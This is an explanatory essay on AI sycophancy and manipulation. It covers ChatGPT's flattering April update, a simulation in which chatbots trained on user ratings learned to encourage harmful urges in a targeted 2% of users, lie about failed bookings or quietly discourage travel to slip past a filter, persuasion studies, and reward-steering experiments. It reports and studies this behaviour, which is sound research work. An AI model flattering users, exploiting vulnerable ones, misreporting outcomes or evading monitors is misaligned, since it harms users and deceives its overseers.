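OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints about flattery started at once. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

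The previous version also had some of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to an update from late March, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the last couple of updates too sycophantic. People kept using that version into the summer. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, or how much of the harm came from training on approval.

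### Approval, engagement and benefit

The reply that a user rates highest, the one that keeps the conversation going longest and the one that gives the best advice can all be different. Suppose a man seriously asks ChatGPT whether he should quit his job and spend his savings on a soggy cereal café. ChatGPT could reply, "What a bold idea. You have great instincts, and people will love it." Or it could reply, "I'd keep the job for now and try a weekend stall first, because few people will pay for soggy cereal."

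The man wants encouragement. If he gets the first reply, he gives it a thumbs-up, closes the app and quits his job. If he gets the second, he gives it a thumbs-down and argues for ten more messages, but he tries the stall, sells two bowls and keeps his savings. The first reply gets more approval, but the second keeps him engaged for longer and helps him more. Chai's simplest rule would have ranked the second reply higher, but only because it started an argument.

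Flattery may increase engagement in other conversations too. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on AI-related delusions, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which chatbots' endorsement of users' delusions was associated with longer conversations. The endorsement may have kept people talking, but people deep in a delusion may also talk longer and elicit more endorsement.

A thumbs-up is probably better evidence that a user liked a response than a long conversation is, but users give it soon after reading the response. In Fortune (2025), a reporter describes asking ChatGPT for feedback on an outline and being told that the material was "amazing" and "a game-changer". The reporter enjoyed the praise at first, then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea. A rating given in the first minute would have reflected only the initial pleasure.

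In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts, OpenAI similarly says it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with the café, since the man will know more in a year. It helps less if the chatbot has changed his standards by then, which is the same problem as asking Bob for his opinion after he has become a conspiracy theorist.

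### A simulation of training on thumbs-up

OpenAI's accounts describe the combined effect of several changes to one model. To isolate the effect of user feedback, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already run experiments in which language models played users and rated a chatbot's replies. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had trained to be safe. After each round, the researchers trained it towards conversations that had earned a thumbs-up and away from those that had earned a thumbs-down, then collected new ratings.

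They built four kinds of conversation in which a bad reply could earn a good rating:

| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about an urge, for example to take drugs or steal | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Hearing nothing about the error | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
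| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user to try |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot behaved well in most of these situations at first, but the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The same thing happened with Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

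Most real people would not thank a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with a mixture of users. Some, called "gameable", rewarded support for harmful urges, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot's input included a short description of each user, which portrayed the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges and give everyone else appropriate advice.

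Of 100 such users, giving sensible advice to everyone pleases 98, and encouraging everyone pleases two. Only a chatbot that tells them apart can please all 100, so training pushes the chatbot towards doing this until it can. The labels in the descriptions made this easier, but the researchers report that the targeting also appeared when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model normally has no information about the particular person who will judge its reply. It can learn what flatters raters on average. A chatbot that remembers its users has far more information about each of them.

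Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in examples from standard safety training, up to 75% of the data, which barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests, but those tests were poor at detecting the problem. The most harmful models often scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training on user feedback, and when only 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference.

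The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about its success, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of travelling, which is harder to catch. In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline examples that passed the filter.

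As with Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated news readers, the researchers built in the opportunity that the training found. The experiments can't show how often real users reward harmful replies, though the 2% result means that a small minority might be enough for a chatbot to learn to give them. They also provide more evidence about exploiting what people already want than about changing it, since the therapy users already had their urges when the conversations began. In the conversations about booking a trip or trying something harmful, the chatbot did learn to steer people's decisions to get better ratings, though Williams and colleagues call their set-up for the harmful choices unrealistic.

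### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real people. The researchers first compared how often 11 language models and people approved of what a user had done or planned to do. The models approved 49% more often. The researchers also picked 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

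The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were at fault. In the third, people chatted for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. Afterwards, participants rated how right they felt they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior.

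| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare the flattering replies with the critical ones. In the live chat, they amount to about one point on a seven-point scale for feeling in the right and half a point for willingness to repair the relationship. When writing to the other person, 75% of people who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. A friendlier tone made no clear difference to these judgments. Labelling a reply as AI made people trust it less, but the reply swayed them just as much.

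Participants nonetheless preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. If a company had collected ratings at that point, they would have come from people whose view of the conflict the chatbot had already shifted, and would have favoured more flattery.

The live chat compared two extremes, though. According to the preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. There was no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical version making people more contrite. It's also unsurprising that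 people preferred being backed to being condemned, and they might have responded better to an adviser who disagreed tactfully.

In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so feeling more in the right was not always a mistake. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the chats, but didn't check whether anyone later apologized less or returned to the chatbot more often.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

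In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users were upset. The Blaze quotes one who wrote, "Killing 4o isn't innovation, it's erasure". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that others said the new model was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend. Altman brought GPT-4o back within days.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, ending a reprieve of about six months. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people.

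These protests are some of the clearest evidence of people acting to keep a particular AI system running. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to produce replies that users liked, and some of those users then pressured the company to keep it. People tend to defend a system they like, as they do a popular television show when a network cancels it, so this could happen without the model having any aim of surviving.

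Usefulness could explain much of the protest over GPT-4o's removal. People complain when a company removes any tool they have built routines around, and GPT-4o may have been better suited to some kinds of writing or conversation. The complaints about coldness suggest that its manner mattered as well as its competence, but a warm manner is part of what makes a chatbot useful to someone who uses it mainly for company. Stronger evidence would show whether people still missed GPT-4o after a month with its replacement, and whether they had wanted this kind of company before they started using GPT-4o. We can't learn either from the protests, and the people who protest are likely to be the most attached.

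Users also wanted different things. In April the loudest complaints were about too much flattery, and in August they were about too little warmth. HH had lasted only a few days and was not the version that people fought to keep.

The users' reaction affected what OpenAI built next. In October 2025 Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and customers could now choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". That same month, according to four unnamed employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. They said his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

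### Measuring sycophancy since the update

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releasing models and treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Its competitor Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI also promised to change its training and its models' standing instructions to discourage flattery.

Early outside checks found some improvement. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found it better at recognizing mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found that GPT-5 responded much better in simulated crises but still poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Both checks focused on vulnerable users, so a model could improve on them and still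 flatter other users about things like their business plans.

Broader tests suggest that flattery is still common. Cheng and colleagues' audit tested models including GPT-5 between March and August 2025. The ELEPHANT benchmark, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, measures how far models protect a user's self-image. *When the market asks no price* reports that on moral questions they did so up to 46 percentage points more than people did. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models affirmed both sides. A model that sides with each party to the same quarrel is probably responding to who is asking, and testers can detect this without deciding who was right.

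Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring audits like these before developers release a model. An average score could still miss a chatbot that behaves well with most people and badly with a few, as the one in the therapy simulation did. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting suspicious replies from the conversations used in training, where such behavior is most likely to show up. Outside auditors can't do that unless the developer gives them access to those conversations.

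## Laboratory programs trained to steer people's choices and opinions

When a feed or chatbot changes what its users do, outsiders usually can't tell whether the company's training favoured that change or it was a side effect. In a laboratory, researchers can set the goal and watch a program learn to reach it. In one experiment, a program learned to steer people's choices just by timing their rewards. Chatbots have also changed people's opinions in experiments, though mostly by giving them information, which need not involve any reward.

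### A program that learned when to reward people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) uses a game with 100 rounds. In each round, a person clicks one of two squares and sees a smiley face if that square carried a reward, or a sad face if it didn't. Before each click, a program sets which squares carry a reward. Its goal is to get the person to click one particular square, the target, as often as possible.

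Each square must carry exactly 25 rewards (smileys) over the game, so the program can't reward only the target. Someone who clicked the same square in every round would collect 25 rewards whichever square it was. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) had proposed this game to test whether mathematical models of learning can shape behaviour better than psychological rules of thumb.

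Dezfouli and colleagues built their program in three steps:

1. They fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had already played the game without an opponent. The network keeps a running summary of a player's choices and rewards, and uses it to predict which square they will click next.
2. They froze this imitation player and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. The adversary scored a point whenever the imitation player chose the target. It learned by a version of Q-learning, the method that Kasirzadeh and Evans used with their simulated news readers. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to practise on real people.
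3. They set the adversary against 157 new people, whom they recruited online. The first network followed each person's choices and passed its summary to the adversary, which set the rewards for the next round.

These people chose the target 70% of the time, so the adversary gained about 20 clicks in every 100 over an even split. It did slightly better against the imitation player, at 76.4%, which suggests that the imitation was good but not perfect.

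The adversary's skill came from the earlier players. Both networks had finished training before the new players arrived, so only the person was still learning during the game.

### How equal rewards can favour one side

A made-up game with ten rounds and three rewards for each square shows how timing can do this. Suppose the program's target is the left square, and the player starts on the left and changes sides after two sad faces in a row.

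| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the left | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reward on the right | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Player clicks | Left | Left | Left | Left | Left | Left | Left | Right | Right | Left |
| Player sees | Smiley | Sad | Smiley | Sad | Smiley | Sad | Sad | Sad | Sad | Sad |

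The player clicks left eight times out of ten. They find all three of the rewards placed on the left and none of those placed on the right, because each reward on the right comes in a round when they click left. A reward they never see produces no reward prediction error, so they learn nothing from it.

The program could use the same six rewards to push the same player the other way. It would leave the first two rounds empty, so that the player moves to the right, then reward the right in rounds 3, 5 and 7 and the left in rounds 4, 6 and 8. The player would click right seven times out of ten. In both games the player behaves quite sensibly, given what they have seen.

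The real adversary did much the same in simulations. It often rewarded the target several times in a row until the imitation player had settled on it. It then "burned" the other square's rewards, as Dezfouli and colleagues put it, by placing them where the player was unlikely to look. Meanwhile it rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later, and briefly rewarded it more often if the player strayed. One simulated player tended to return to the target after finding nothing on the other square. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after each failed try.

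In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted much smaller networks to people's behaviour. They found that in a choice task of this kind, an adversary changed how the modelled player responded to missing a reward, but not to getting one. That would be consistent with a player who has learned to put up with sad faces on the target square.

These tactics depend on an accurate model of the learner. The adversary trained on human data got a simulated Q-learning program to choose the target only 55.2% of the time. An adversary trained on Q-learning did little better against the imitation of human players, at 58.1%. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a schedule that reacted to each choice likewise got the learner to choose the target 70% of the time with the right model of the learner and 52% with the wrong one. Putting all the target's rewards first and all the other square's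 rewards last, as a rule of thumb about first impressions might suggest, produced 55%.

They also launched a competition to test such schedules on people. According to *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, the organizers paired each of 3,521 participants with one algorithm and didn't tell them that the two sides carried equal rewards. One entry assigned rewards to the target side in a regular pattern with lengthening gaps, and suspended the pattern when the person chose the other side. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that designs based on quantitative models worked best.

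The 70% result shows that a machine can learn to reinforce people's choices, but not that anyone came to prefer a square for its own sake. Nobody checked what the players did after the rewards stopped.

### Provoking mistakes and building trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same approach in two other tasks. In the first, people saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common ones, which made up 90%, and hold back for the rare ones. The adversary could only choose when the rare shapes appeared. It couldn't change how many there were or see how people were doing. It learned to put more of them towards the end, when people had tended to make more mistakes. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This effect is small, and it isn't reinforcement, because the adversary changed what people had to respond to and gave them no rewards.

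The second was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the program. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the program decided how much to send back. One version of the program had learned to earn as much as possible. It began with generous repayments, which encouraged people to invest more, then cut them sharply and sent back nothing in the last round.

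Another version had learned to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. If someone invested 10 units, for example, the program received 30 and could send back about 10, which left each with 20. This version produced a smaller gap in earnings, so the same method can serve people's interests if someone chooses a suitable goal.

Other researchers have used similar methods for cooperative ends. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) also trained networks to imitate human players, then trained a program to maximize the players' combined return by sharing out resources. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, a program learned to win the players' votes.

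### Selecting replies that change minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how to make chatbots better at changing political opinions. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Most comparisons were with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

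The team trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the software sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 possible replies. Chai's software chose replies in much the same way to keep people talking, and using the method for persuasion required only changing what the reward model predicted.

The researchers also fine-tuned the chatbots, training them directly on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. A third comparison used two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be about the same size but that OpenAI had trained differently after the first stage of training.

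| Training | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, on open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning, on open models | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

A small version of Llama shifted opinions by about 9 points with the reward model, up from about 6 without it, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained heavily. The researchers suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar for selecting among them to make much difference.

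The March version of GPT-4o may be the one OpenAI restored after withdrawing its flattering April update. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about how it trained this version for outsiders to say what made it more persuasive, and training on approval ratings is only one possible cause.

Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The models that made the most claims tended to be the most persuasive, but they also made more mistakes. When the March GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An AI system did most of the fact-checking, but its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

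The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The loss of accuracy looks more like a side effect of training and instructing models to make a lot of claims than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

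### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first posted June 2026) compares AI models with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI models had no special training in persuasion, only instructions to use information.

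Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary participants by 4.7. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, these debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points, still well short of AI's effect.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner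 had lied.

The last experiment measured behavior. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, £1 is a small sum, and the money came from the study.

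### The difference between reinforcing and persuading

In the clicking game, the adversary reinforces clicks on the target without giving people any argument for choosing it. If the smileys came equally often whatever the person clicked, and at times unrelated to their choices, the adversary could not use them to steer those choices.

Persuasion by argument changes what people believe about an action or an issue, and it doesn't have to reward them for agreeing. People who gave to Save the Children after talking to Claude ended up with less money. In the 2025 study, the reward model scored the chatbot's replies, which rewarded the chatbot but not the person reading its arguments.

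A conversation can both reward people and inform them. A chatbot that responds warmly whenever someone gives ground may be reinforcing agreement, and neither opinion study rules this out, but the evidence points more towards information. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of the AI's replies, people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by six or seven. The investment game also does both, because a generous repayment rewards the investor and suggests that the other player can be trusted.

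This difference affects how to tell who is training whom, because a machine may change what its users think without rewarding them. Changing someone's mind with accurate evidence may help them, and good teachers do it all the time. Persuasion is harder to defend when the machine selects evidence for its effect on the user and nearly a third of that evidence is wrong.

### Persistence and goals outside the laboratory

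There is better evidence about how long persuasion lasts than about reinforcement in the clicking game. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their later study in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the opinion conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave. One conversation seems to have a small lasting effect on opinions at best. But people may talk to a chatbot every day, and nobody has tested whether the effects build up.

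All these participants agreed to take part and were paid. People in the clicking game earned 40 cents plus a cent for each smiley, so they had little reason to care which square they chose. They also had only two options, and the adversary controlled the rewards for both. A person using an app can put the phone down, and the app competes with meals, friends and other apps. Few people may want to argue about policy with a chatbot for 15 minutes unless they are paid, although political campaigns reportedly already use AI to text with voters.

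The researchers also chose the goals, such as clicks on an arbitrary square or agreement with a randomly assigned opinion. A company would more likely train for purchases, subscriptions or time spent, and a program might increase those in quite different ways. The company's program would have some advantages over Dezfouli's adversary, because it could follow the same people for years and wouldn't have to reward leaving as much as staying.

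## Electrical stimulation that rewards the brain directly

The program in the clicking game could reward people only with smiley faces worth a cent each, and anyone who got bored could look away. An electrode in the right part of the brain can reinforce behaviour without food, money or approval, and the stimulation is much harder to ignore. Researchers have used such electrodes to steer rats through rubble. A few people have also had them, and at least one could hardly stop using hers.

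### Rats that pressed a pedal for current

The psychologist James Olds discovered by chance that electrical stimulation of the brain could act as a reward. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he was giving a rat brief bursts of current to the brain while it wandered around an open space, and noticed that it kept going back to where it had received the last burst. He and Peter Milner then tested the effect, and reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) that it occurred with current to the septal area, near the front of the brain, and to some other regions.

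Olds described the method in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958). A rat stood in a small box with a pedal, and stepping on the pedal sent up to half a second of current into its brain. When the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the current was rewarding, they pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour. With electrodes in the best places, they pressed it 5,000 to 7,000 times an hour, or up to two times a second.

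Olds wondered whether this was just a compulsion brought on by a cramped box, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats' average time on the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds on day one to 12 seconds on day four. They evidently remembered the reward and went looking for it. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats put up with more pain to reach the brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did to reach food.

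One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed for stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then started again at the same rate. But the appetite for direct stimulation isn't always endless. Rats with electrodes further forward slowed down a lot when they could press all day. One pressed about 1,000 times whether it had one hour a day or all 24.

The prediction error formula suggests why it sometimes might. Suppose pressing a pedal brings food worth 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of pressing climbs towards 10 and stops there, because fully expected food no longer surprises the rat. Now suppose a pulse of current sets the prediction error to 10 every time, however much the rat expected. The value of pressing goes up by 1 with each press and reaches 100 after 100 presses. This example is oversimplified, because electrodes excite many kinds of cells,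 and because dopamine activity in the mouse experiment with odours and light dipped when an expected pulse failed to arrive, so the brain may be able to subtract some of what it expects. But the example shows how a device that supplies the teaching signal could bypass the limit that expectation puts on ordinary rewards.

### Guiding rats by remote control

Olds's rats chose when to press the lever, but in *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (Talwar, Xu and Hawley, 2002), a person with a transmitter decided when to stimulate the rats' brains. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the research, and Sanjiv Talwar hoped that guided rats might one day search collapsed buildings, according to Science News' *Rescue Rat*.

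The team fitted five rats with electrodes and a backpack of electronics. One electrode went into the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that carries reward signals. The other two went into the areas of cortex that process touch from the left and right whiskers. Training in a maze then worked like this:

1. As the rat approached a turning point, the operator stimulated one of the whisker areas, which mimicked a touch on that side of the face.
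2. If the rat turned towards the touch, the operator stimulated the reward pathway.
3. If the rat turned the other way, it got nothing.

Operators could also make a rat move forward using only the reward pulses, as CBS News reported. The trained rats could follow instructions from up to 500 metres away, according to Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control*. Operators took them through pipes, along raised ledges and runways, up trees and ladders, and over piles of broken concrete. They could send the rats into brightly lit open spaces, which rats normally avoid.

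In a newspaper report by Steve Connor, Talwar said that the rats "worked within their instincts" and seemed to weigh the difficulty of an obstacle against the pleasure of getting past it. So the operator's control had limits, because the stimulation, though a very strong reward, had to compete with the rat's other motives.

Later work shows that much of the control depended on learning. Rats follow the whisker signal only because they have been rewarded for doing so. According to *Motor Behavior Regulation of Rat Robots Using Integrated Electrodes*, stimulating the whisker area makes untrained rats turn unpredictably. Stimulating the reward pathway makes them lift their heads and twitch their whiskers, but doesn't reliably make them walk forward.

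This is the clearest case so far of an outsider training the learner. The operator chooses the route, and the rat can only follow it or refuse. The operator uses the rat's turns to decide when to reward it with pulses to its reward pathway. Nearly all the lasting change is in the rat, although human trainers also improve with practice. *A Novel Method for the Locomotion Control of a Rat Robot* describes the method's heavy reliance on trainers' experience as a drawback.

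Rats take one or two weeks to learn the steering signals and need retraining every few days to stay sharp. After more than a week off, they have to get used to the stimulation again. Talwar told Clarke, in *Here come the Ratbots*, that without their backpacks the animals are just like any other rats. So the effects of even very strong reinforcement can wear off when the rewards stop, at least for a habit this artificial.

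The operator doesn't have to be a person. *Automatic Training of Rat Cyborgs for Navigation* describes an effort to automate the training of rats with the same three kinds of electrode. *Intelligence-Augmented Rat Cyborgs in Maze Solving* combines such rats with a computer to get through mazes. The rat and the computer are in a sense already a merged system, in which the rat works for pulses that the computer controls.

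### What happened to people

Unlike rats, people can explain why they press. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, described two patients who could stimulate their own brains and report how it felt. He concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One of the two kept pressing a button that made him irritable, because he felt that he could almost recall a memory and was trying to get it back. The number of presses would have been a misleading measure of his satisfaction.

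Heath's experiments give some idea of what stimulation can feel like, but they are poor evidence about how well it works or how often it causes harm. They involved few patients, and he relied a good deal on his own reading of how they felt. Many of the patients were seriously ill people in psychiatric care who may have found it hard to refuse, and much of the work came before the United States required independent ethics review for such research. In 1972 he and Charles Moan reported stimulating the brain of a gay man to try to make him attracted to women. They treated a normal sexual orientation as an illness and used brain surgery to try to change it. As part of the experiment, they arranged for a prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory.

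The best-documented case of compulsive use came from ordinary medical treatment. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) described a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She could control the stimulator, and it gave her erotic sensations. According to the report, as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she used the stimulator all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current.

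The patient wanted the stimulation but did not fully approve of wanting it. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then soon after demanded it back. A company that scored the device by hours of use would have ranked her as its best customer, without recording that she had begged for limits. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. A single case can show that this happens but not how often, and most patients who have stimulators today can't turn up the current as they please.

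Deep brain stimulation now mainly treats movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Doctors place electrodes in regions that help control movement, but these lie close to circuits involved in mood. One 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's became severely depressed when doctors stimulated a point 2 mm below the one that relieved her symptoms. Her depression was reversible, and none of the 19 other patients treated successfully at the same centre had it. Patients elsewhere have become impulsive or manic.

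Dutch doctors reported in 2004 that stimulation had relieved a 62-year-old man's severe Parkinson's but made him manic, and he had run up large debts. They could not find a setting that controlled both the Parkinson's and the mania. They turned the stimulator off, judged that he was now able to decide for himself, and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

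This is almost the reverse of the example of Bob, who objected in advance to becoming a conspiracy theorist. The Dutch patient agreed in advance to a state of mind that he knew would be disordered. But he accepted the mania so that he could move, so his decision doesn't show that he endorsed the wants that came with the mania.

Some experimental treatments deliberately target reward circuitry. In 2021, doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, described a woman with severe depression that other treatments had not relieved. Her implant detected a pattern of activity in the amygdala that went with her symptoms, then briefly stimulated an area in and around the ventral striatum. Engineers call this a closed loop, because what the device records determines when it stimulates. She reported feeling much better, though she was only one patient. Unlike any phone, the device could respond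 to her brain state by acting directly on the circuitry that registers rewards.

In that case the patient wanted the depression gone, and her doctors set up the device to treat it. A loop that used the same hardware to lengthen sessions with an app would differ only in what triggered the pulses. Write access to reward circuitry is therefore not harmful in itself, and who sets the goal matters most.

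### Implants that read movement

Most implants that people use to control computers only record brain activity, and few can stimulate the brain yet. About a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted interface in clinical trials by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

Neuralink's main product, Telepathy, is one of these. A surgical robot places flexible threads of electrodes in the motor cortex, which plans and directs movement. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, the electrodes pick up the activity, and software called a decoder turns it into cursor movements or clicks.

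The implant works well enough to be useful. According to Neuralink's own figures, collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an able-bodied person with a mouse transmits about 8 to 10 bits per second, and several participants have matched this. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute. This is remarkable for people who can't move their hands, but it is only about as fast as other people can already type or use a mouse, so the implant has not yet delivered the faster link that Musk wants for merging.

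Here the human trains the machine. By October 2026 Neuralink was using more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings to improve its decoders, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. One participant said that with a new version the cursor "just glided where I wanted it to go". In another test, the company moved a decoder from one person to another, keeping 99% of its internal numbers fixed, and it worked better than the second person's existing decoder. People also adapt. They begin by trying to move a hand, and within minutes they think only about where the cursor should go.

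AI can also guess what the person is trying to do. Kao calls such a program a copilot in *Brain–Computer Interface Control With Artificial Intelligence Copilots*. Suppose the decoded signal points somewhere between a web browser and a message from a friend. If the copilot predicts that the person wants to open the message, it can nudge the cursor towards it, which saves effort when the prediction is right. When it's wrong, the person has to steer the cursor back, and some people will probably open the message instead. The copilot's designers therefore have some influence over which option is easiest to choose, even though the device sends nothing into the brain.

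In November 2026 Neuralink connected an implant to Grok, xAI's chatbot. A participant in VOICE, Neuralink's trial for people who have lost the ability to speak, could direct a Grok agent to carry out tasks on a computer, according to Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). He also phoned his wife using a synthetic voice. The link to Grok is close to what Musk means by a third layer, but it was a prototype with one user, and Neuralink published no figures on speed or accuracy.

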